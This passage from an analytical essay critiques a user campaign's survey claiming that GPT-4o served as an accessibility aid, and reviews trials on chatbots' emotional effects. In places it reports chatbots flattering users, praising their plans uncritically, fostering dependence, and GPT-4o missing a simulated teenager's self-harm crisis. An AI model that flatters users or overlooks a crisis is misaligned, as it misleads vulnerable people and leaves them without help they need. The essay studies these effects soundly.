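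They recruited respondents on 4 December through the #keep4o hashtag on X and r/chatgptcomplaints, a Reddit forum. The invitation didn't say who would receive the answers, but it said they would support "evidence-based advocacy", among other things. Respondents therefore knew that strong answers might help save the model. Someone unsure whether to choose "moderate" or "significant" had a reason to choose "significant", even without intending to deceive.

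Even so, a survey like this is better evidence than the 4o Resonance Library, whose page *How many people has GPT-4o transformed?* was meant to document "health reclaimed, anxiety conquered" and similar changes. Duchesne and Xu asked everyone the same questions, offered answers such as "does not assist", and removed 14 people who failed their checks.

### What respondents reported

Of the 645 respondents, 421 still used GPT-4o and about 130 had used it but left ChatGPT. About two-thirds of these current and former users reported a disability or a physical or mental health condition, and many reported several. Of the 362 who reported at least one, 236 (65%) called the model a significant or essential accessibility aid.

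The main measure was "life state", a single rating of functioning and wellbeing from 1 to 10. Respondents rated their lives before GPT-4o, during stable access to it, and after 7 August 2025, when OpenAI first removed it. Between the first two periods, current users with a condition recalled an average gain of 4.14 points, and those without one recalled an average gain of 3.10. Both gains are large, since the maximum possible gain is nine points.

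Most current users with a condition had looked for a replacement, and about 95% of those who looked said no other model met their needs. But people who had found a good replacement had less reason to keep using the model. Among people who had left ChatGPT, 34% of those who had used it mainly for accessibility had found a suitable alternative, compared with 49% of the others.

Of 78 autistic users, 90% said GPT-4o served as a "cognitive bridge" whose stable patterns helped them process information and prepare for social situations. Duchesne and Xu themselves warned that this figure may be too high. The only positive answers available were that the model helped "significantly" or was essential, so users it helped a little had no accurate answer to choose.

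### Is the effect comparable to that of antidepressants?

Duchesne and Xu's boldest claim is that GPT-4o's effect is comparable to that of antidepressants or exercise. They based it on R², the share of the variation in one measure that another measure predicts. Among 255 current users with a condition, reliance on GPT-4o for accessibility, rated from 1 to 5, predicted 8.4% of the variation in recalled gains.

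For antidepressants, they used an advantage over placebo of about 0.30 to 0.36 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.) In a trial with two equal groups, a difference of d standard deviations converts to R² like this:

R² = d² ÷ (d² + 4)

If d is 0.36, R² is 0.13 ÷ 4.13, or about 3%. GPT-4o's 8.4% therefore looks better than an antidepressant.

The conversion is correct, but the two percentages measure different things. In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign people to the drug or the placebo, and R² describes how much outcomes depend on that assignment. In the survey, everyone had used GPT-4o, so R² describes only how strongly two of their answers were correlated. If GPT-4o had raised everyone's life state by exactly four points, there would have been no variation for reliance to predict, and R² would have been zero despite the large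 benefit.

R² can also be high for a useless product. Suppose GPT-4o improved no one's life, but people who liked it gave generous answers throughout the survey. They would say they relied on it heavily and their lives had greatly improved, while less enthusiastic users would rate both lower. This is shared-method bias, in which two answers agree partly because the same person gave both, on the same form and in the same mood.

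A modest amount of this bias could produce the survey's result. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things rise and fall together. If each answer has a correlation of 0.54 with how much the person likes GPT-4o, and nothing else connects the answers, they will correlate with each other at 0.54 × 0.54, or about 0.29. Squaring that gives an R² of about 8.5%, almost exactly what Duchesne and Xu found. The calculation doesn't prove that liking explains their result, but the survey can't rule it out. They adjusted for hours of use, age, gender and whether people lived in the United States, none of which measures liking.

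The report gives a range of 8.4% to 12.1% for GPT-4o's accessibility benefits, but reliance alone accounts for 8.4%. The 12.1% figure comes from a statistical model that also includes those four other factors.

The survey also found that reliance predicted 21.7% of the variation in how much harm people expected from losing GPT-4o. Shared-method bias is probably worse for this finding, because someone who calls a model essential has nearly said already that losing it would be harmful.

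To compare GPT-4o with an antidepressant, researchers would need a similar group of people who didn't get GPT-4o. *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response* (Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle, 2023) analysed data on 57,313 people with severe depression from 232 trials. The median patient improved by 46.7% on an antidepressant and by 33.3% on placebo. Without the placebo groups, researchers might have attributed the whole 46.7% to the drugs, instead of about 13 percentage points. The survey's gain of 4.14 points is like the 46.7%, because it includes the effects of everything else that changed in people's lives while they were using GPT-4o.

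### Remembering life before GPT-4o

The 46.7% has another advantage over the 4.14 points because researchers rated the patients' depression both before treatment and at the end. Duchesne and Xu's respondents gave all three ratings in December 2025, so some had to remember how they had felt more than a year and a half earlier.

Memory can exaggerate improvement. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* covered people who had hernia or gallbladder operations. Ratings from before and after surgery showed that their symptoms improved a lot. The improvement looked even larger when judged by what patients remembered, and the overestimate was greater six months after the operation than soon after it.

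Memory can also hide improvement. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* illustrates this with an imaginary patient, Bill, who rates his health at five out of ten six months after prostate surgery. He thinks he was at nine before the operation, but he also thinks he told his doctor six at the time. The doctor's file shows he said three. Depending on which number the doctor uses, Bill is four points worse, one point worse or two points better.

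Bill had partly forgotten how anxious he was before surgery. He had also learned how bad symptoms could get, which changed his idea of what a six meant. GPT-4o's users may have shifted in the other direction, because a lonely person who then finds good company, from a model or anyone else, may remember the earlier period as worse than it seemed at the time.

How people feel when they answer also matters. Some studies, including *Responsiveness of PROMIS and Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) Depression Scales*, measure change by asking patients to rate their current mood on two occasions and subtracting one rating from the other, because recalled change may depend more on the patient's state after treatment. Duchesne and Xu's respondents answered after four months of conflict with OpenAI, which could easily have made the period of stable access look better by comparison than it was.

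Their third rating suggests this may have happened. After 7 August, current users with a condition recalled losing 4.1 points, all that they had gained, even though they still had GPT-4o. Users without a condition recalled losing 3.8 points after gaining about 3, so they ended up worse off than before they first used the model. Some respondents were probably also using the scale to express their opinion of OpenAI's conduct. Taken literally, these figures would be an argument against offering such a model, since people could lose so much when the company changed it.

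Recalled ratings can still be useful. *Single-Item Patient-Rated Helpfulness and Improvement as an Alternative to Standardized Questionnaires* suggests that therapy patients' later judgements may prove a good marker of whether treatment worked, though it notes that such judgements have given higher estimates of benefit in surgery. Recalled ratings are most useful when researchers can check them against earlier records. A few of the survey's respondents might have had clinic or diary records of this kind.

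### Who answered and who didn't

Even if respondents remembered perfectly, we could not tell from the survey how common these benefits were, because people chose whether to answer. The following example uses invented numbers to show how large this problem can be.

Suppose a model has 100,000 users. It helps 5% of them, harms 5% and makes no difference to the other 90%. Someone shares a survey link under a campaign's hashtag, where the users the model helped are most likely to see the link and care about it.

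| Effect of the model | Users | Share who answer | Respondents | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 68% |
| Harmed | 5,000 | 0.5% | 25 | 7% |
| No difference | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 25% |
| All users | 100,000 | | 365 | 100% |

The survey shows that the model helped 68% of respondents, when it helped only 5% of users.

Average scores are skewed in the same way. Suppose the model raised life state by five points for each person it helped and lowered it by five for each person it harmed. The average change across all 100,000 users is zero, but among the 365 respondents it is (250 × 5 − 25 × 5) ÷ 365, a gain of about 3.1 points.

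If the model had 10 million users who answered at the same rates, 36,500 would respond, and 68% of them would still report that it helped. If a support group for people harmed by chatbots sent out the survey instead, the first two response rates might swap, and 68% of respondents would report that the model had harmed them.

We don't know the real response rates for Duchesne and Xu's survey. They wrote that the sample was self-selected and that nobody should generalize from it to average ChatGPT users without further studies. Their results suggest that the survey largely missed people who gave up GPT-4o because it flattered them, bored them or made them ill. Former users were invited, but of the 129 who said why they had left ChatGPT, 125 cited routing, in which OpenAI kept switching them away from GPT-4o, and 103 gave it as their main reason. People who disliked the model were unlikely to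 be following a campaign to keep it.

Companies' own surveys also miss dissatisfied customers. Steenhout (2026), in *Phone-only support leaves some disabled people out*, describes a client who concluded from an exit survey that phone support was better for customers, but those who couldn't use the phone never saw the survey. An AI company that surveys only its active users will likewise miss people who left because the model harmed them or because the company withdrew a model they needed.

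### The follow-up and the claims built on it

On 2 February 2026, four days after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, Duchesne and Xu emailed a second survey to respondents who had a disability or condition and had said they used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. About half of them, 110 people, replied. The follow-up therefore left out anyone who hadn't already reported a benefit, and it reached the rest during a campaign to stop the retirement.

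Its results were extremely favourable. Three-quarters of respondents said their connections with other people had improved during stable access, and only one person (1%) said they had worsened. In its press release of 10 February, the #keep4o community cited the 1% figure as "directly refuting" the idea that GPT-4o isolates people. But only people who called GPT-4o an accessibility aid received these questions, and someone it had isolated would probably not have called it that.

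The campaign handled therapists' opinions even less carefully. Of 75 people who answered a question about this, 47% (about 35 people) said their therapist viewed their use of GPT-4o positively, and none said their therapist was concerned. In the press release, this became "47% of surveyed users", and in its case file of May 2026, the #Keep4o Community put it under the heading "Therapists Agree". But nobody had asked the therapists, and patients may have told them only about the conversations that went well.

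The press release also used the wrong evidence for its claim that retiring GPT-4o would harm disabled people disproportionately. It quoted the 21.7% figure, which compares disabled users who relied on the model more with those who relied on it less. Duchesne and Xu had made the relevant comparison separately, and found that users with a condition averaged 3.79 on a five-point scale of expected harm, while users without one averaged 3.55.

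By this stage campaigners were calling GPT-4o a "proven accessibility aid". The survey report itself had overstated some results, above all in its comparison with antidepressants, but it also included a page of limitations. The press release and the case file left those limitations out. A developer who receives such a summary should read the original report before accepting or dismissing the findings.

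### What users said about routing

The answers about routing are more reliable than those about life before GPT-4o, because OpenAI had begun switching sensitive conversations to other models only about ten weeks before the survey and had publicly confirmed it.

Among the 421 current users, 92% said switching had happened when they shared personal experiences or feelings, and 71% said it had happened during creative writing. Nine in ten felt that ChatGPT had dismissed honest communication. Eighty-six percent said they felt a need to censor themselves, and 77% said they had begun to avoid personal or difficult topics.

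Duchesne and Xu also asked whether worries about routing had led people to avoid GPT-4o at a difficult moment. In reply, 47% said they had lost necessary support at a critical moment. The share was 55% among users with a disability or condition and 35% among others.

In their summary, Duchesne and Xu mistakenly described the 55% as users with "the highest accessibility benefits", and the case file repeats the error. The comparison was between people with and without a condition. Some of the gap may exist because users with a mental illness may discuss distress more often, so a system that judged every message by the same standard would still switch them more often. Duchesne and Xu argue that this unequal burden is evidence of "disparate impact", a legal term for a rule that applies to everyone but disadvantages a protected group. To support that argument, they would need to know how routing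 affected disabled users in general, including those who never saw the hashtag.

According to the case file, routing also harmed the sleep, stress or wellbeing of 70% of respondents. The survey question behind that figure covered everything since 7 August, including GPT-4o's sudden removal, so the answers can't separate the effects of routing from those of the removal.

Outside the survey, Wu found that about 8% of classifiable posts with the campaign's hashtag were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to how the model behaved. These users raised the subject without being prompted by a questionnaire, although they too were campaigners.

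Users could be wrong about when ChatGPT had switched models. According to the case file, it sometimes displayed GPT-4o's name at the top of the screen while the data attached to a reply showed that automatic selection was on. A user could miss a switch, or blame routing for a poor answer that GPT-4o had written. The press release also says that any personal language could trigger a switch, even without signs of distress. OpenAI could check both complaints in its logs, which should record which model wrote each reply.

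It is harder to tell whether the switched replies left people worse off, because the survey would record the same answer from people who benefited and people who didn't. Someone whose plans GPT-4o had been praising might feel dismissed by a model that questioned those plans, and might be safer as a result. Someone who wanted to talk about a bad day might feel just as dismissed and only lose some comfort.

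Self-censorship is a problem in either case, because if people close to a crisis learn to hide it from ChatGPT, a system that looks for signs of distress won't find them. OpenAI could test for this by checking whether users it had switched were later more likely to stop raising personal subjects than similar users it hadn't switched. It could also count how many stopped using ChatGPT and ask some of them whether they had turned to friends, another chatbot or nobody.

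### What remains after these corrections

The survey is still good evidence that GPT-4o helped some people manage a disability or illness. Even if half of the 236 people who called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid were exaggerating, that would leave more than a hundred who weren't. Whether they were attached to the model is a separate question from whether it helped them with a task.

Other evidence makes such users' accounts more credible. Months before this survey, and before routing began, Lai found posts from people who had built GPT-4o into their work. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), which has no stake in GPT-4o, surveyed AI users with and without disabilities across the United States for *The AI Quagmire*. Participants reported benefits in communication and productivity, but also persistent accessibility barriers and a preference for dealing with people when privacy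 was at stake. These findings support the claim that AI can be an accessibility tool, but not the claim that only GPT-4o can meet these users' needs.

The survey's answers about specific needs may be the most useful to a developer. Among the autistic respondents, 87% said they could communicate with GPT-4o naturally, without "translating" themselves first, and 54% valued its predictable patterns. Of the 62 people who used its voice mode, 34 said speech was essential to how they processed information, and six had motor or visual limitations that made text difficult. A company could try to preserve these features in a newer model, or at least test whether the newer model has them before removing the old one.

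Duchesne and Xu suggest that accessibility may depend more on continuity than on a model's abilities. This is a good hypothesis because it would explain why people rejected models with better test scores. It also predicts that some users would struggle after any abrupt change, even one that others considered an improvement. Users have often given another explanation, that the newer models are cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claims behind the #keep4o protests and reached the conclusion in its title. If that is right, a developer who tried to satisfy these users by adding warmth might fix the wrong thing.

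The follow-up also covered alternatives to routing. Of 108 people, 94% said they would sign a waiver taking responsibility for their own use, 62% would accept unobtrusive safety messages, and only 18% would accept referral to a human. These respondents were sure that GPT-4o was good for them. A waiver might suit them but fail to protect someone in the early stages of a delusion, who would probably be just as sure.

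### A better survey

Duchesne and Xu published their questions and analysis code, offered the raw data to researchers and invited readers to look for bias. Several of the problems described above are visible only because they did so. They also criticized studies by OpenAI and MIT for not measuring people's wellbeing before they began using AI. It is fair to ask for that baseline, but their own survey relied on respondents' memories for it.

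Another group of volunteers could improve on their work without much money. They could recruit through disability organizations and general forums, under a neutral title such as "AI and daily life", and ask about GPT-4o only after the questions about wellbeing. They could publish their planned analysis in advance and survey the same people every month. AFB's survey shows how to reach people who would be missed by recruiting through a hashtag. AFB developed its questions with more than 15 disability organizations, used plain language, included a comparison group without disabilities, and let people answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language.

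Supporters could even run a blind trial. In *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues (2021) recruited people who planned to take tiny, regular doses of drugs such as LSD. Of these participants, 90% called themselves active advocates of the drugs' therapeutic use. Following online instructions, they put their doses into opaque capsules, made identical empty ones, and sealed each week's supply in an envelope with a code that only the researchers could interpret. They then chose which envelopes to open by random draw.

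After four weeks, the 191 people who finished had improved on the psychological measures, including those who took only empty capsules, and the groups did not differ significantly. Microdoses had small short-term effects on mood and anxiety, but Szigeti and colleagues could explain these by participants correctly guessing what they had taken.

A similar trial of GPT-4o could use an app that gave each volunteer GPT-4o for one month and a newer model for another, in random order, without naming either. Volunteers would rate their day each evening and guess which model they had. The guesses would be essential because many volunteers would recognize GPT-4o's style. If the ratings followed the guesses and not the actual model, expectation would be the more likely explanation for them. Switching models halfway through could itself upset people who depend on continuity, so researchers would have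 to analyse the days just after the switch separately.

Such a trial would have to begin by 17 December 2026 to fit in even a single four-week period, because OpenAI will close the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o to outside developers on 14 January 2027. Those versions also differ slightly from the model that users are mourning. According to Wu, OpenAI withdrew the version that matched ChatGPT's from its developer service in February 2026 and never released a dated copy of it, so only OpenAI can still test it.

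OpenAI could also run a much better survey than any volunteer could. It had already carried out what it called the largest study of how consumers use ChatGPT, published in September 2025 as *How people are using ChatGPT*. It could have surveyed a random sample of everyone who regularly used GPT-4o in June 2025, including people who had since stopped. It could also have compared the past use of people who did and didn't respond, and sent reminders to underrepresented groups.

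OpenAI could have measured the effect of losing GPT-4o by letting a randomly chosen half of its users keep it for two more months, instead of removing it from everyone on 13 February 2026. Suppose average life state had fallen by 0.9 points among those who lost the model and by 0.2 among those who kept it. The difference of 0.7 would be a fair estimate of the harm from removal over that period, and separate results for disabled users would show whether they suffered more. Because people would know whether they still had the model, the estimate would include their disappointment at losing it, which is also an effect of removal.

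OpenAI has an interest in the answer too, since keeping an old model running costs money and a finding of serious harm would be embarrassing. It would therefore need to publish at least its questions and code, as Duchesne and Xu did. It should also let outside researchers choose the main measure before anyone sees the results.

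## What have systematic studies of emotional use of AI found?

Nobody has published a trial that randomly assigned attached users to keep or lose GPT-4o, so no study directly tests the claim that removing it hurt people. But researchers have run randomized trials on related questions with thousands of people, and one team followed users of a companion app for a year. People often feel better right after talking to a chatbot. Over about a month, tools built for therapy have eased depression and anxiety, while general chatbots have barely changed average loneliness or mood. Heavy users tend to be lonelier, but it is unclear how much of that loneliness the chatbots cause.

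### Relief on the day, and well-being a year later

How much a chatbot comforts someone depends partly on whether they wanted to talk to one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. The analysis covered 944 people in two experiments, one using GPT-4o and one using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

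People who chose the AI and got it found their conversation more empathetic and enjoyable than people who talked to a human did. People who wanted a human but got the AI rated it no more empathetic than the human listeners. When another AI model scored the transcripts, the AI's replies to both groups were scored as equally empathetic, so the difference was probably in how people received them.

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o had also chosen their model, often over newer ones. They may be right that it comforted them unusually well, but a developer shouldn't expect it to have the same effect on people who never asked for a warm model.

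A single conversation also affected whether people would choose an AI for a future emotional conversation. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70% said they would, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Using an AI companion may therefore create some of the demand for one.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested companion chatbots more directly in the six studies of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). They measured loneliness before and after a single session, and over several days in one study. Loneliness fell after people talked to the companion. Asking the same question twice can prompt people to report a change, so in the sixth study they asked only afterwards. In another experiment, they compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a chatbot that could only do basic tasks, to find out whether feeling heard explained the relief.

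Using AI for emotional relief could help in the short term but still leave people lonelier over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who used it heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being. Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the association.

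The association was small. Each standard deviation of higher initial intensity was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first or whether something else, such as a breakup, affected all three. The 63% of users who didn't return may also have fared differently.

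### A month with a warmer model

To tell whether a warm model causes changes in its users, researchers have to decide who gets one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. They took Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights are public, and adjusted its internal calculations as it wrote to create five versions that differed in friendliness. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, described feelings and tried to build a relationship.

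The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version of the model, and also assigned them to discuss either personal matters or politics. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was four points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with a warm version felt about six points sadder when conversations ended, and their wish for AI companionship in future was about six points stronger. Moderately warm versions had the largest effects, and the most effusive one put some people off.

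Average emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, was the same with warm and cold versions, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. A large average benefit or harm over the month is therefore unlikely. Social health didn't clearly differ either.

Kirk and colleagues found that people assigned to discuss personal topics with an AI ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This gap may reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing feelings. The personal group did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group did better. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

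Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the model more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. They call 23 the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, but the harm here is a pattern in weekly ratings, not a diagnosed illness.

Ratings can mislead, so at the end the researchers let participants take extra time to say goodbye to the model, and about 44% did. The rate was highest with the moderately warm version, but overall it didn't clearly differ between warm and cold versions. The effect on attachment was therefore more consistent in self-reports than in behavior.

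### The trial of GPT-4o itself

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial of GPT-4o, the model that the campaigners want back. The researchers asked people to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

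The groups differed very little. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the voice groups finished 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than the text group. People assigned personal topics finished 0.03 points higher than those free to choose their own topics, but were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The expressive voice did not make people more dependent than text did.

These figures compare people who used ChatGPT for equal amounts of time. But people talked for longer because of the expressive voice, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. The figures therefore exclude any effect the voice had by lengthening conversations, even though a company that releases such a voice gets the longer conversations too.

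At the end of the study, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent on it. Newspapers reported this result, but the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to heavy use, so it doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily has bad consequences. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the month, but every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could also explain the change.

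Shi and colleagues later went back to this trial to see whether people's preferences had changed. After a month of daily conversations, people leaned more towards AI and away from humans for personal matters, but only when the conversations had become personal.

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used an AI model to search more than three million conversations from ordinary use for signs such as loneliness, affection or requests for support. It concentrated on people who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode. Even among these people, most almost never showed a given sign. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

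Phang and colleagues also ran a survey, which drew 4,076 replies, and found that heavy users were slightly more likely than others to be upset by changes to the model's voice or personality. OpenAI therefore had evidence of users' attachment to a particular model months before it first removed GPT-4o.

Together, the two studies show that usage records can be misleading on their own. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, where researchers assigned participants to voice or text, text conversations were generally more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably tend to choose voice, but a company with only its own logs might have concluded that voice made conversations more emotional.

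OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint summary, reported that emotional engagement with ChatGPT "is rare in real-world usage". That fairly describes conversations, but even 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time would have been more than four million people. The summary also acknowledges that platform-wide averages may miss effects on such a small share of users.

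### Tools built for therapy

Chatbots designed for mental health have produced better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, tested an app called Flourish over a semester. Loneliness fell both among people who had the app and among those who didn't, but it fell faster with the app, and only that difference is evidence that the app helped. Resilience rose only among people with the app.

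*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) describes a shorter trial that randomly assigned 254 adults to a survey, either alone or followed by one session with a chatbot that helps people rethink a breakup. The session reduced distress, and a smaller advantage seemed to last through the following month. Writing about the breakup for the same length of time might have helped too, and Menzel and colleagues call for comparisons with other activities.

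The best-known trial, of a chatbot called Therabot, involved people with more serious problems. Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing Therabot since 2019. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Michael Heinz and colleagues used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) explains that 106 of them, chosen at random, could use Therabot as much as they liked for four weeks. The others went on a waiting list.

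Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did. Landes, in *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study*, gives the best-known figure, a fall of up to 51% in symptoms of depression, which doesn't subtract any improvement among people on the waiting list. Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), described the trial as consisting of 106 people, which leaves out the comparison group. People on the waiting list also knew they weren't getting Therabot, so some of its advantage may have come from hope and attention.

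Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed users of a mental health chatbot called Ash for four weeks and compared their later answers with their earlier ones. This is much weaker evidence than a study with a comparison group would provide, because many users may have started at a low point and improved anyway. Van Swearingen and Hull are also affiliated with Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. The team usefully points out that earlier studies rarely checked for harms such as an inflated view of oneself, which a flattering chatbot might well encourage.

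These trials support the claim that a chatbot can relieve distress, but they don't establish that GPT-4o did. Heinz and colleagues distinguish Therabot from companion chatbots, which can be very engaging but haven't been trained or tested to treat mental illness. The lack of benefit in Kirk and colleagues' trial isn't evidence against Therabot either, because their model wasn't meant to treat anyone.

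### Did newer models lose their empathy?

In March 2026, Michael and Anastasia Keeman tested the campaigners' complaint that GPT-4o's successors are cold. For *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, they wrote 14 conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. They ran every conversation five times with GPT-4o and two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and a scoring program graded the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

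| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy hardly differed between the models, and the small gap could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis but less careful with advice. The result the Keemans considered most serious came from a conversation with an imaginary 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

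The crisis result matters because users can't easily report this kind of failure. A teenager may find a warm reply comforting and never realize that it didn't address the danger.

The empathy result is less convincing as an answer to the campaigners. The Keemans instructed every model to "be warm", which could have evened out the differences in manner that users noticed. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller version of the main GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o. The scripted user couldn't react to a cold reply, and nobody in the test had months of shared history with a model. The scores were close to 9, which left little room for one model to stand out.

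The scoring program is also a product of the Keemans' company, and they did not check its grades against those of human clinicians. Their test is reasonable evidence that the newer models can respond to feelings, but only a blind comparison by real users could show whether those models seem colder.

The Keemans suggest that people remember GPT-4o for its best moments, because its replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it has no comparable following. They reply that few people used o4-mini for personal conversation. That may be right, but their test didn't involve users, so it can't show what users remember.

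### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Suppose students average 14 on a loneliness scale at the start of a university term. A month later, those with a warm chatbot average 12, those with a cold one 13, and those with none 11, because most students have made friends by then.

Looking only at the warm group would show that loneliness fell by two points. Comparing the chatbots would show that warmth helped by one point, and comparing the warm chatbot with no chatbot would show that it made people one point lonelier than they would have been without it. All three findings would be correct, but only the last addresses whether to offer the chatbot at all.

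Fang and colleagues' trial is also a poor test of what happens to someone who talks to a model for hours every night. Participants averaged about five minutes of use a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

The results also depend on who is studied. Depressed adults who answer an advertisement for help have more room to improve than a cross-section of the British public, and Character.AI's users already liked talking to chatbots.

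Studies also measure different things at different times. Kirk and colleagues' participants felt better straight after talking to a warm model, but their health was no better at the end of the month. A company that relied on ratings after each conversation would have chosen the warm model without learning that it brought no lasting benefit. Users giving testimony can also confuse immediate comfort with lasting benefit, for example when they remember many comforting evenings and conclude that their lives improved.

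### Does the missing baseline matter?

Duchesne and Xu, who ran the campaign's survey, object that neither of the OpenAI and MIT studies measured people's well-being before they began using AI. Suppose a man's loneliness fell from 9 out of 10 to 5 during his first year with ChatGPT, and he then joined a study and stayed at 5. The study would record no change, although ChatGPT may have helped him a great deal. It would also record no change for a woman whose loneliness had risen from 2 to 5 before she joined, so the missing baseline can hide harm as well as benefit.

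The objection holds for Phang and colleagues' analysis of ordinary use, which began tracking people only once they were already heavy users. Duchesne and Xu add that a personal crisis can increase both distress and chatbot use. Phang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the changes they saw.

The trial differs because it randomly assigned participants to groups. About half of them already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week, but randomization should have balanced their histories across the groups. The comparison between voice and text would be fair even without a baseline measure of loneliness.

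But randomization supports only comparisons between conditions that the researchers assigned, such as voice and text. They didn't assign anyone to go without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT is better than nothing. They didn't assign heavy use either, so Duchesne and Xu's point about personal crises applies there too. The trial also can't measure a benefit that people gained before it began. If the man has already improved by four points, another month of short conversations may add nothing.

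More than 60% of the people who enrolled in the trial didn't finish it or didn't meet its requirements. If lonely people dropped out of the text group more often than the voice group, the remaining groups would no longer be balanced.

The trial has another baseline problem that Duchesne and Xu didn't raise. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness before the trial, but first measured emotional dependence after a week of use. If one version of the chatbot had made people more dependent in the first few days and had no further effect, adjusting for the week-one score would have removed most of that effect from the results.

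### How an average can hide harm

Even a perfect trial can find no average effect when a model strongly affects many of its users. Suppose researchers compare a companion model with no chatbot and find the following effects on a loneliness scale, where a minus sign means less lonely:

| Group | People | Effect on each person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with close friends | 800 | −1 | −800 |
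| Isolated people | 200 | +4 | +800 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0 on average | 0 |

The trial's main finding would be that the model has no effect on loneliness. A campaign drawing on the first group and a support group drawing on the second could both be telling the truth. The pattern could also be the reverse, with the model helping isolated people and harming those who would otherwise have seen their friends. Researchers would need separate results for each group to tell which pattern is correct.

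Researchers can calculate separate results for people with a particular trait only if they record that trait before the trial and recruit enough people who have it. Fang and colleagues had about 109 people in each of their nine groups. If 5% of participants had a history of psychosis, each group would have had about five such people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Testing many traits creates the opposite problem. If a chatbot affects everyone equally and researchers test 20 unrelated traits at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter. This is a reason for caution about Fang and colleagues' exploratory findings, such as greater loneliness among people who attach easily to others. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* corrected for the number of tests and found no reliable differences between subgroups.

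Fang and colleagues found that, among people who were already highly dependent after the first week, those with the expressive voice ended up less dependent than those with text. This subgroup result needs to be replicated, but the trial doesn't support the common assumption that a warmer voice must be worse for vulnerable users.

### What can a trial say about rare disasters?

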